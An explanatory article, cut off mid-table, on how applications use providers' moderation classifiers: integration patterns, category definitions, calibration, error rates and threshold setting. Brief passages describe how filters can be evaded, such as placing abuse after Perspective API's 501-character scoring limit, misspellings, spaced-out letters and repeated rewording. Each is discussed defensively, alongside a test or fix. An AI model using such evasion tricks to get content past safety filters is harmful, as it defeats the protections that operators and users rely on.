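# Using a model provider's moderation classifier as an application's safety filter

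## How a provider's classifier comes to filter an application

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that takes text or an image and returns a label or a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each of several categories of harm, such as hate, self-harm or violence. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Mistral AI all run such classifiers and offer them to other companies through a moderation API, an interface that accepts content and returns the results. A developer building a chatbot, a forum or a writing tool can therefore have a working filter without training a model. The application sends each message to the provider and accepts or refuses it based on the results. Engineers use the word guardrail for any component that checks what enters or leaves an AI application and blocks some of it.

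The provider builds and runs the classifier. The developer has an application policy (its own rules about what the application may accept and show) and answers to users when the filter's decisions don't match that policy. A classifier can be very good at detecting what its provider means by "hate" and still be a poor fit for a particular application.

### The path of one message

Suppose an application helps novelists write crime fiction, and a user types, "My character wants to steal a coat from a department store. How does she get past the tags?" Before the language model receives this text, the application sends it to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. The endpoint returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of thirteen categories, plus one overall flag. The "illicit" category covers advice on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example of a phrase that fits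 it. For the novelist's message, the illicit score might be 0.7 and the overall flag true.

The developer's code now reads the results and applies a rule to decide what happens to the message, so the same scores can lead to different outcomes in different applications. One rule might block anything above 0.9, send anything between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human reviewer, and pass the rest. Under that rule, the coat question would go to the reviewer. A homework helper for schoolchildren might block every flagged message, whatever its scores. The crime-fiction developer might drop the illicit category from the rule after complaints from novelists.

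If the message passes, the language model writes an answer. A well-designed application checks that answer the same way, because a harmless question can still lead to an answer that breaks the rules.

### Separate call, attached scores, default filter

Developers connect a classifier to an application in three main ways, and they differ in who does the blocking.

In the crime-fiction example, the developer's code makes a separate call to the moderation API, waits for the scores, and only then decides whether to call the language model. This requires an extra request and some code, but it gives the developer the most control. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a service that works this way and returns only confidence scores, with no flag, so every developer using it has to pick the thresholds (the scores at or above which content counts as belonging to each category).

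OpenAI can also return moderation scores with a model's reply. The developer adds one field to the request, and the response includes scores for both the user's message and the reply. The model writes its reply regardless of the scores, and OpenAI tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy and to review them before showing anything to a user. Many chat applications stream replies, displaying the text as the model produces it, but the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, so the user has already seen the text by the time the application can check the scores. A refusal can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content being refused. When the model calls outside tools, the check covers the arguments and outputs of those calls if they appear in the conversation, but not the tools' names and descriptions.

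A default filter blocks content without any action by the developer. Microsoft applies one to all the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure except Whisper, the speech-recognition model. The filter grades prompts and replies as safe, low, medium or high in severity for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it blocks anything graded medium or high in any of the four categories, though developers can reconfigure it. When it blocks something, the application receives either an error instead of an answer or an answer marked as cut off by the filter, along with the name of the category responsible. A developer who has never thought about moderation may first learn of the filter when a customer's request fails.

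Some products fall in between, because the provider's servers do the blocking but only if the developer asks for it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a guardrail that checks the user's input against all the developer's chosen policies in parallel. If the input fails, the user gets a message the developer wrote in advance, and AWS charges for the check but not for the language model. If the input passes, the model answers and the guardrail checks the answer too, replacing it or masking parts of it if necessary. AWS charges the full amount for a blocked answer because the model has already written it. Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes an equivalent feature that checks only the input and lets the developer set a threshold for each category in the request.

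Any of these checks can fail to run, so developers have to decide what their application does when that happens. Mistral AI provides a setting that blocks the request if its moderation service fails. OpenAI can return an error in place of an attached score, and an application that doesn't check for the error may let the message through unexamined. Developers who care more about preventing harm than avoiding interruptions will want to block messages when the check fails, while those running a customer-service line may prefer to let them through.

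### Who decides what

The provider makes some of the filtering decisions long before any message arrives. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company assembles training data in a repeating cycle, using de-identified real-world data, expert annotation and synthetic examples. In doing so, OpenAI decides what counts as a violation, and developers who call the API accept that definition. The provider also decides when the service ends. Jigsaw, a Google unit, will close its widely used Perspective API after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

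| Decision | Who makes it | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Which categories exist and what they cover | Provider | OpenAI has 13, Mistral AI 11, Google Cloud 16 |
| Which training examples count as violations | Provider | Annotators work to the provider's definitions |
| Default threshold | Provider | Mistral AI picks the values that do best on its internal test set |
| When the classifier changes | Provider | AWS updates its models automatically |
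| When the service closes | Provider | Jigsaw set the date for Perspective API |
| Threshold actually used | Developer, if the provider returns scores or allows changes | Otherwise the default stands |
| Block, pass or human review | Developer; under a default filter, the provider until the developer changes it | Microsoft's filter returns an error |
| What to do when the check fails to run | Developer, where the service offers the choice | Mistral AI has a setting for it |
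| What the blocked user reads | Developer | AWS returns the developer's own text |
| How a user can appeal | Developer | The provider has no dealings with the user |

Google Cloud tells developers to test its moderation scores and find thresholds that suit their business, and it disclaims responsibility for how developers interpret or use the scores.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter can block acceptable content (over-moderation) or let violating content through (under-moderation). Suppose a developer collects 1,000 messages, has people judge each one against the application policy, and runs them all through the classifier.

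| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates the application policy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier flags, here 38 out of 950, or 4%. The false negative rate is the share of violating messages that it misses, here 10 out of 50, or 20%. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation APIs, treats a high false positive rate as a sign of over-moderation and a high false negative rate as a sign of under-moderation.

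Recall is the share of violating messages that the classifier catches, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. It equals 100% minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged messages that violate the policy, here 40 out of 78, or about 51%.

Nearly half the flags in this example are wrong, even with a false positive rate of 4%, because acceptable messages outnumber violating ones nineteen to one. Precision falls further when violations are rarer. If only 5 messages in 1,000 broke the rules and both error rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag about 40 others, for a precision of roughly 9%. A developer who blocked every flagged message would then block about ten acceptable messages for each violating one.

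All four figures depend on whose policy is used to judge the content. The example uses the developer's, as it should for a developer, but providers test against their own labels and tend to publish a different statistic. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across levels of recall as the threshold changes, with 1 as a perfect result. When the classifier was released in September 2024, its results on a test set of public text ranged from 0.950 for sexual content down to 0.637 for threatening harassment. These numbers are useful for comparing classifiers on the same data, but a developer can't work out from them how many customers a given threshold will wrongly block. The only way to learn that is to build a table like the one above from the application's own traffic.

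### Services and prices in December 2026

Several of the main services are free. OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation endpoint within rate limits, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* page lists its current text classifier as free.

The paid services are harder to compare, since each provider counts in its own unit. Checking a million messages of 1,000 characters each gives a rough common scale:

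- At the rates in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list, the content filters in Bedrock Guardrails would cost $150.
- Google Cloud's *Model Armor*, a newer product that screens prompts and replies for attacks and data leaks as well as harmful content, would come to about $25, at roughly four characters to a token (the chunk of text in which language models count).
- The older text moderation service in Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* bills by the 100 characters and would cost nearly $5,000.

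Google Cloud's current price list for Natural Language shows $5.00 beside the 100-character unit, but this is presumably the price of 10,000 units, since it would be absurdly high for one. A 2025 Indonesian version of the list, *Harga Cloud Natural Language*, gives $0.0005 per unit, and Hartmann and colleagues recorded the same amount.

*Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) announced a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 text records and $1.50 per 1,000 images. Microsoft now sells the service as Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, and its current rates are harder to determine because it refers customers to a price calculator for the rate under their own agreement. Amazon also sells two classifiers outside Bedrock, Rekognition for images and video (AWS, *Amazon Rekognition pricing*) and Comprehend for text (AWS, *Amazon Comprehend*).

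| Service | Accepts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Text; images for some categories; no audio | Free |
| Mistral AI Moderation 2 | Text | Free |
| Microsoft Content Safety | Text, images, both together | 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month free, then per 1,000 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails content filters | Text, images | $0.15 per 1,000 units of up to 1,000 characters; $0.00075 per image |
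| AWS Rekognition moderation | Images, stored video | $0.001 per image for the first million a month; $0.10 per minute of video |
| AWS Comprehend toxicity detection | Text | Per 100 characters, with a 300-character minimum |
| Google Cloud Natural Language moderation | Text | 50,000 units of 100 characters a month free, then $0.0005 per unit, less at high volume |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | Prompts and replies | 2 million tokens a month free, then $0.10 per million |

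### Why developers choose this

Price is the obvious reason to use a provider's classifier. Even the paid services cost little compared with a salary. In an AWS example, a support chatbot handles 1,000 questions an hour, and content filters plus a list of forbidden topics cost $0.90 an hour. Hartmann and colleagues describe human review, the traditional alternative, as expensive, hard to scale and damaging to reviewers, many of whom are outsourced workers who look at distressing material for as little as $1.80 an hour. There is therefore also a moral argument for a classifier that spares people some of this work.

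The larger saving is probably in labelled data. To train a classifier from scratch, a developer needs many examples of each kind of harm and people who can label them consistently. A new application needs a filter on its first day, before it has any traffic to draw examples from. Each additional language adds to the work. OpenAI replaced its classifier in September 2024, and *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the new model did better than the old one in 98% of 40 languages, with some of the biggest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. Few small companies could have assembled a test set in that many languages, let alone the training data.

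A provider's classifier is quick to integrate. Azure's default filter needs no code, and OpenAI's attached scores need one extra field in a request the application already makes, plus a few lines of code to read the result. Amazon markets its image service to companies with no machine-learning staff. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation*, the service has no minimum fees or upfront commitments, so a developer can try it on a few hundred images and then stop using it.

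Using a provider's classifier also spares developers the work of updating one themselves. People invent new slurs and new ways to evade filters, so a classifier that nobody maintains becomes less effective. AWS says it updates the models behind its guardrails partly to deal with new kinds of attack. Customers get these updates automatically, though AWS still advises them to keep testing. Providers also have their own reasons to maintain their classifiers well. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), which announced the company's moderation service, said the API was the same one that moderated Le Chat, the company's own assistant.

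Established companies use these services too. OpenAI names Grammarly, which makes writing software, and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs among its customers. Grammarly uses the API as part of its safety guardrails, and ElevenLabs runs it alongside tools it built in-house.

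## What the category names cover and what is left undisclosed

A moderation API returns its results under short category names, and the provider's documentation usually describes each one in a sentence or two. The classifier learned each category from many thousands of examples, which people labelled by following much longer instructions. Developers rarely see the instructions or the examples, so they have to guess from the name and description how the classifier will treat a borderline message.

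### How a provider makes a category

OpenAI has published one of the fuller accounts of how a moderation classifier is built. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the development of an earlier OpenAI classifier that handled only text.

The classifier's developers started with a written policy that divided undesired content into sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. For the first three, the policy also listed content that annotators should accept. It treated erotica as undesired but accepted medical and sex-education material. Derogatory stereotypes counted as hate, but quoting someone else's hateful remark to comment on it did not. Threats were undesired, while neutral depictions of violence in context were acceptable.

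People can still easily disagree about how to apply a policy like this, so OpenAI wrote detailed labelling instructions for its annotators, whom it found through outside vendors. Staff met regularly to review ambiguous messages, including ones on which the annotators and OpenAI's own auditors had disagreed. They then added examples to the instructions and made the wording more precise.

The annotators labelled messages from several sources, including customers' traffic. Because violations are rare in ordinary traffic (0.04% of the prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm), the researchers supplemented random samples with messages that the current version of the classifier scored highly and others that scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. About 40% of the messages chosen this way fell into at least one undesired category, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. To check the annotators'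 work, auditors relabelled a small sample in each category. OpenAI treated the auditors' answers as correct, so if an annotator and the auditors disagreed about what counted as hate, the annotator's label was considered a mistake.

Finally, OpenAI trained the model on the labels. The policy text is never part of the model's input, and the model can learn patterns that nobody intended. Markov and colleagues report that early versions classified the words "black women." as hateful with high confidence. The phrase "all immigrants." could also trigger a hate prediction on its own, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to correct such errors, which reduced but didn't eliminate them. The content a classifier flags can therefore differ somewhat from the provider's published category definitions.

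### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI's June 2026 information sheet defines each category of the current classifier and states which kinds of input it covers.

| Category | What it covers | Input |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | Text |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | Text |
| hate | Hate based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste | Text |
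| hate/threatening | Hate that includes violence or serious harm towards the group | Text |
| illicit | Advice or instructions on committing illicit acts | Text |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | Text |
| self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm, including suicide, cutting and eating disorders | Text, images |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | Text, images |
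| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or instructions for it | Text, images |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services, but not sex education or wellness | Text, images |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | Text |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury | Text, images |
| violence/graphic | The same, in graphic detail | Text, images |

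Under these definitions, hateful content about chess players, OpenAI's own example, is harassment, because chess players aren't one of the listed groups. Age isn't on the list either, so abuse of old people presumably counts as harassment. A developer who blocked messages on the hate score alone could let both through. Immigrants are harder to place, since the list includes nationality and ethnicity but not immigration status. A sentence calling all immigrants repulsive counted as hate in the 2022 training data, but it's unclear from the current definition whether it still would.

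The "sexual" category depends on purpose. OpenAI excludes sex education from it, so a leaflet about contraception falls outside it. If an adult on a support forum describes abuse she suffered at twelve, her account shouldn't count as "sexual" because it isn't meant to arouse anyone, but it has sexual subject matter and involves a child. The definition of "sexual/minors" doesn't mention survivors' accounts, so a charity running the forum would need to know how the classifier treats them before launch.

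The "violence" category is very broad, since war reports, murder mysteries and first-aid manuals all depict death or injury. The 2022 policy made an exception for neutral depictions, but the current definition does not. The example image in OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence. A developer who had read only the 2022 paper might expect the classifier to let such an image pass.

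OpenAI's example for the "illicit" category, "how to shoplift", reads more like a request for advice than advice itself, so the category seems to cover the question as well as the answer. OpenAI doesn't specify whose law makes an act illicit. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in most of Canada and a crime in many other countries. In 2022, Markov and colleagues acknowledged that much of their data came from a US-centric context, and their subcategory for illegal sexual activities mapped most closely to US law.

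A category's definition isn't always enough to predict what the classifier will flag. A refusal such as "I can't help you build a bomb" gives no advice, so it doesn't fit the definition of "illicit", but the classifier may flag it anyway. The most likely explanation is that it responds partly to vocabulary, as the earlier classifier did with "all immigrants." A developer who checks the model's replies should therefore test a batch of refusals before using the classifier to block replies.

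### When a score of zero means "not checked"

Seven of the thirteen categories cover only text. When an application sends an image with no accompanying text, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for all seven because the classifier doesn't check images for them. A photograph of a racist poster gets 0 for hate, and a photographed page of bomb-making instructions gets 0 for "illicit". These scores are therefore not evidence that the content is absent, as a score near 0 would be for a written message.

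The gap matters most for "sexual/minors". The developer of a photo-sharing application might see zeros in that category for months and conclude that the service has no sexual images of children, when nothing has checked for them. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material, and not to send suspected material to this classifier. Approved organizations can use a separate image classifier for that purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* urges developers to consider such misuse as early as possible, especially if their products support messaging or uploads.

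Developers can spot these zeros because each OpenAI response includes a field listing the input types that each category's score applies to. An application can then record "not checked" instead of 0. Developers can also extract the words in an image with text-recognition software and submit them as text, but this won't help with a hateful symbol that has no words. A voice application has to transcribe speech before checking it, which loses the speaker's tone.

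### What OpenAI disclosed in 2022 and in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 sheet covers the training data in one paragraph and refers readers to the 2022 paper and a launch post for details of data generation and annotation. But the paper describes an older classifier with eight categories, so it can't cover how annotators labelled the five added since: "illicit", "illicit/violent", "harassment/threatening", "self-harm/intent" and "self-harm/instructions". It also can't cover how they labelled images, because OpenAI introduced image input with the current model, which is built on GPT-4o.

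| | 2022 paper | June 2026 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8, all for text | 13, of which 6 also cover images |
| Content that OpenAI accepts | Lists examples for sexual content, hate and violence | Mentions only sex education and wellness |
| Labelling instructions | Explains how staff revised them | Not included |
| Annotators | Hired through vendors and vetted by counsellors | "Expert annotation", with no details |
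| Languages | About 5% of training samples not in English | Better accuracy across 40 languages, but no breakdown of the training data |
| Weaknesses | Bias around identity terms, misspellings, letters separated by spaces | Bias around identity terms |
| Test results | Text | Text only, although six categories accept images |

Developers now have less information about how OpenAI draws the boundaries of its categories than they had about the 2022 classifier, although the current one makes more kinds of judgment. This is partly because a research paper has room to describe an annotation procedure, while most developers reading an information sheet want to know what the service does. The sheet is also easier to use than the paper because it puts every definition in one place.

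OpenAI's own research suggests that the missing instructions matter. Markov and colleagues found that when instructions weren't precise enough, annotators relied on their own judgment and labelled the data inconsistently. A developer with only a one-sentence definition is in much the same position. Two developers could read the definition of "self-harm" and disagree about whether the classifier would flag a memoir of recovery from anorexia.

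OpenAI's public test set from 2022 contains text samples labelled under the taxonomy of the time, so a developer can look up how annotators treated quoted slurs or fictional violence. Those labels cover only the older categories. The 2026 sheet includes results on the public data for all thirteen categories but does not identify who labelled it for the newer five.

Other providers have disclosed just as little about their models. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues list a date for the underlying model only for OpenAI and Google Cloud, and a model type only for Amazon.

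### The same names at Microsoft

Microsoft uses four categories for the harmful content that OpenAI divides into thirteen, and their definitions differ. Microsoft's definition of violence includes language that describes weapons and guns, so it covers a hunting shop's product page. OpenAI's definition would cover the page only if it depicted death, violence or injury. Microsoft also lists bullying and intimidation under both violence and self-harm, while OpenAI has a separate category for harassment.

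Microsoft deals with acceptable uses through its severity grades. The "safe" grade covers content that may relate to one of the four categories but uses the terms in a general, journalistic, scientific or medical context. This definition is useful to a developer of a medical application, and OpenAI's sheet has no equivalent. But it doesn't show where the annotators drew the line, for example, between a nurse's question about overdoses and a worrying question from someone who says she is a nurse.

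### Perspective's definition and its labels

Jigsaw published part of its labelling scheme for Perspective API, so outside researchers could compare the definition developers saw with the one annotators used, and the two didn't match.

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, quote the instructions given to the crowd workers who labelled the training data, which defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public definition requires both conditions, but the labelling scheme accepted either.

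Suppose someone on a football forum writes, "What a load of crap, you muppet, see you at the match on Saturday." The comment is rude but unlikely to drive a friend away. Someone else politely writes, "I think most of us would be more comfortable if you posted somewhere else," which could well make the target leave. If "unreasonable" doesn't cover the second comment, neither meets the public definition, but both could count as toxic under the workers' instructions.

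It is hard to tell how much this changed the scores. Rieder and Skop describe workers rating each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label. That label doesn't show whether the workers were reacting to rudeness or to the chance that someone would leave the discussion. A forum that tolerated swearing but didn't want comments to drive people away couldn't use the toxicity score to separate the two.

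The link between toxicity and leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, so toxic content evidently makes some readers stay longer. Whether a comment drives someone away depends on who reads it, and the classifier's only input is the text.

Some of Perspective's other categories came directly from comment moderation at The New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments dating back to 2007, along with its moderators' tags. One resulting category, "likely to reject", estimated whether the Times's moderators would have rejected a comment, and other news outlets later used it. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, recalled that most rejected comments had the single tag "inflammatory". He said his team would have used somewhat finer tags if it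 had known at the start what they would be used for. Outlets that adopted the category were therefore applying the Times's moderation standards, including the shortcuts its busy moderators took.

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's published documentation also left out that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, roughly 80 words of English. Longer posts still received a score, so developers had no reason to suspect that the classifier had ignored the rest. Someone could fill the first 501 characters with friendly text and then add any amount of abuse without changing the score. Developers can test any classifier for this problem by placing an obvious violation at the end of a long, harmless text and seeing whether the score changes.

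Perspective's flaws are unusually well known because Jigsaw released so much material about it, including its own evaluations of bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that it was worse than closed competitors, for which no comparable evidence exists. If OpenAI's annotators worked from instructions that differed from the published definitions, an outsider would have great difficulty finding out.

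### Reasons for keeping the details private

Privacy is the clearest reason for withholding data. Markov and colleagues cited privacy and legal reasons for not sharing test data that contained customers' traffic. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts, and removing their names doesn't always hide their identity. For "sexual/minors", publishing real examples could be a crime. These are good reasons to keep the messages private, but they don't apply to the labelling instructions, which a provider can illustrate with invented examples. A provider can also release labelled examples without exposing its customers, as OpenAI did with a public test set built from web pages and model-generated text.

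Information about annotators is more sensitive, since researchers want to know their backgrounds and beliefs to trace bias in the labels. Hartmann and colleagues want this information published but accept that collecting it would mean holding more personal data about annotators. A provider could reduce the risk by publishing only totals, such as the number of annotators in each country.

Commercial motives probably play a part too. Good labelling instructions take a lot of work, and a competitor could copy them.

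The other common argument for secrecy is that people who know exactly how a filter works can write messages that get past it. Perspective's 501-character limit is a strong example, because anyone who knew about it could exploit it immediately. But outside researchers found the limit by testing, and an abusive user could have done the same. Developers who didn't know about it had no reason to apply the simple fix of splitting long posts into pieces and checking each one.

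The case for hiding labelling instructions is weaker. Anyone with access to OpenAI's free endpoint can keep rewording a message until its score drops, without knowing the instructions. OpenAI has also published details that would be more useful to an evader, such as the 2022 classifier's trouble with misspellings and spaced-out letters. Explaining how annotators treat recovery stories would do little to help someone get abuse past a filter, but it would help the developer of an eating-disorder forum decide whether to use the classifier.

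## Turning a score into a decision to block

To choose a threshold, a developer has to know how often messages with a given score break the rules. That rate depends on the application's traffic as much as on the classifier.

### What a score measures

OpenAI describes a score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. This confidence doesn't measure how severe the content is. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the filters on its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. The Gemini filters block on probability alone, so a developer who raises the threshold to allow mild violence may also let through severe content that the classifier is unsure about. The filters on Google's cloud platform, described in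 *Safety and content filters*, give each category separate scores for probability and severity.

In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) tested whether OpenAI's self-harm scores could be used to measure severity. A psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels, from a passing mention of suicide to a past or imminent attempt. The researchers then used thresholds to convert the scores into the same four levels. The scores separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones well, but were poor at identifying the exact level. The better of two scoring methods put 21 of the 54 posts that expressed distress or passive suicidal thoughts in the most severe level, along with 69 of the 123 posts from the level just below it. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, so better ones might have reduced these errors. Even so, an application that shows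 a gentle message above 0.5 and calls for emergency help above 0.9 would be using the score for a purpose OpenAI didn't design it for.

### Calibration

A classifier's scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of violations. For example, about 70% of the messages that score about 0.7 should violate the policy. Checking calibration requires many messages because a single message can't show a frequency.

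Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error. They group a model's predictions into bands by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each band. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, then makes 20 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, and the weighted average is 16 points.

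Real classifiers are often about this far off. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine openly available models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error for any model was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 on models' replies, and the researchers consider anything above 10 poor. Several models gave most of their predictions a confidence above 90%, whether or not the predictions were right. The researchers left out commercial moderation APIs because the APIs' scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

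OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a September 2024 forum announcement, that its current classifier's scores are "designed to represent the probability" that content violates the relevant policies. Neither the announcement nor the June 2026 information sheet includes a measurement of how well they do so. In the announcement's sample response, the text "I want to kill them!" with a picture of a crowd scores 0.63 for threatening harassment and 0.30 for harassment. By OpenAI's definitions, all threatening harassment is also harassment, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. Scores can be right on average and still contradict each other on a single message, but developers would be wise to test the claim before relying on it. The policies are also OpenAI's, so even a perfectly calibrated score gives the probability of breaking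 OpenAI's rules rather than the developer's.

Perspective API's scores also run from 0 to 1, but Jigsaw normalised them on an artificial mix of half toxic and half non-toxic comments, as Hartmann and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper. Suppose that in such a mix, 90 toxic comments and 10 acceptable ones score about 0.9. On a forum where only one comment in 200 is toxic, there are 199 acceptable comments for each toxic one. If both kinds score as they did before, every 90 toxic comments at 0.9 will come with about 1,990 acceptable ones, so the probability that a comment scoring 0.9 is toxic is about 4%.

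In *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (2020), Vidgen, Staton and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human judgements of tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05 step of Perspective's range, 1,000 in all, and had five trained annotators judge them by Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of about 0.2 that a tweet would be judged toxic. The annotators disagreed a great deal (one found 12 toxic tweets and another 103), but Perspective's scores were well above the frequency of toxic tweets that any of them found.

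The researchers then fitted a curve that converts Perspective's scores into probabilities. They tested it by fitting it to 80% of the tweets and applying it to the rest. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.25 to 0.06, where 0 is perfect. This kind of recalibration makes the scores usable in a calculation, but it leaves the order of the tweets almost unchanged, so it doesn't make the classifier better at telling toxic tweets from acceptable ones.

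### OpenAI's precision-recall figures

The area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenAI reports for each category, depends only on how the classifier ranks messages. To compute it, researchers sort the messages from highest score to lowest and lower the threshold one message at a time, recording precision and recall at each step. A common version, average precision, averages the precision recorded each time the threshold reaches a violating message. If ten messages include three violations, ranked first, second and fifth, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87.

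These are OpenAI's results for all thirteen categories, which date from the classifier's release and don't cover newer datasets or models.

| Broad category | Area | Narrower category | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 | sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.875 | violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.841 | self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| | | self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| harassment | 0.832 | harassment/threatening | 0.637 |
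| hate | 0.790 | hate/threatening | 0.711 |
| illicit | 0.747 | illicit/violent | 0.725 |

Every narrower category scores lower than the broad one it belongs to. Threatening harassment may be harder to recognise than harassment in general, but it is also probably rarer in the test set, and rarity alone lowers the area. A classifier that ranked messages at random would get an area roughly equal to the share of violations, so about 0.5 if half the messages were violations and 0.02 if one in 50 were. OpenAI's sheet doesn't give the share for each category, which makes it hard to compare 0.637 with 0.950. It also doesn't give the thresholds behind OpenAI's true-or-false flags.

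### What happens when violations are rare

In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 3.3% and a false negative rate of 20.9% for Perspective on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments. Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 violate its policy, and its classifier has the same error rates.

| | Violating | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
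| Flagged | 396 | 3,284 | 3,680 |
| Not flagged | 104 | 96,216 | 96,320 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Precision is 396 out of 3,680, or about 11%. The same two error rates give a precision of 96% on the audit's test set, where half the comments were hateful. To raise the application's precision to 50% without missing more violations, the developer would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%, roughly an eighth of the measured one.

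Even this calculation may be too generous, because the error rates can be higher on live traffic. The audit used only comments that all annotators agreed on, but an application also receives ambiguous ones. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published Civil Comments, so Perspective may do better on that dataset than on text from elsewhere.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared how well hate speech classifiers perform on existing academic datasets and on a random sample of tweets. Annotators labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from all those posted on September 21, 2022, in eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. Perspective's average precision in English was 58.9% on the academic datasets and 10.1% on the random tweets. The English sample contained only about 80 hateful tweets, so the 10.1% figure is fairly uncertain,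 but performance also fell in nearly every other language and country.

The rarity of hate speech explains part of the fall. Much of the rest comes from content that resembles hate speech. On average, almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were insults or swearing that targeted no group, which were far more common on Twitter than hate speech. Other false positives quoted someone else's hateful remark or were replies that nobody could judge without the tweet they answered. The academic datasets also contained too little political hate, a common kind of hate speech in the random sample.

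Developers can adjust a benchmark's precision for how rare violations are in their application, but this doesn't correct for a change in the false positive rate. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026), a test of models that look for bad practice in software automation files, has a small example. After adjustment for the share of faulty files in a historical collection, the benchmark results predicted 77.9% precision for one model. Its actual precision on the collection was 71.7%, because its false positive rate was 14.9% there, up from 9.5% on the benchmark.

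### Working out a threshold from costs

Once a developer has a calibrated probability, the choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let p be the probability that a message violates the application policy. Letting the message through costs something only if it is a violation, so the expected cost is p × (cost of a miss). Blocking it costs something only if it is acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block). The developer should block when

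p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block).

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a miss).

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) credits this way of balancing the two errors to a 2001 paper by Elkan. Only the ratio between the harms of the two errors matters, so the developer doesn't have to put an absolute value on the harm of a hateful message. The developer only needs to decide how many acceptable messages would be worth blocking to stop one violation.

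Suppose the novelist's question about stealing a coat has a 0.7 probability of breaking the rules of whichever application receives it. The developer of the homework helper decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block. For the crime-fiction tool, where blocked novelists cancel their subscriptions, a wrong block is four times as bad as a miss.

| | Homework helper | Crime-fiction tool |
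|---|---|---|
| Cost of a miss | 9 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrong block | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold | 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 | 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of passing the question | 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |
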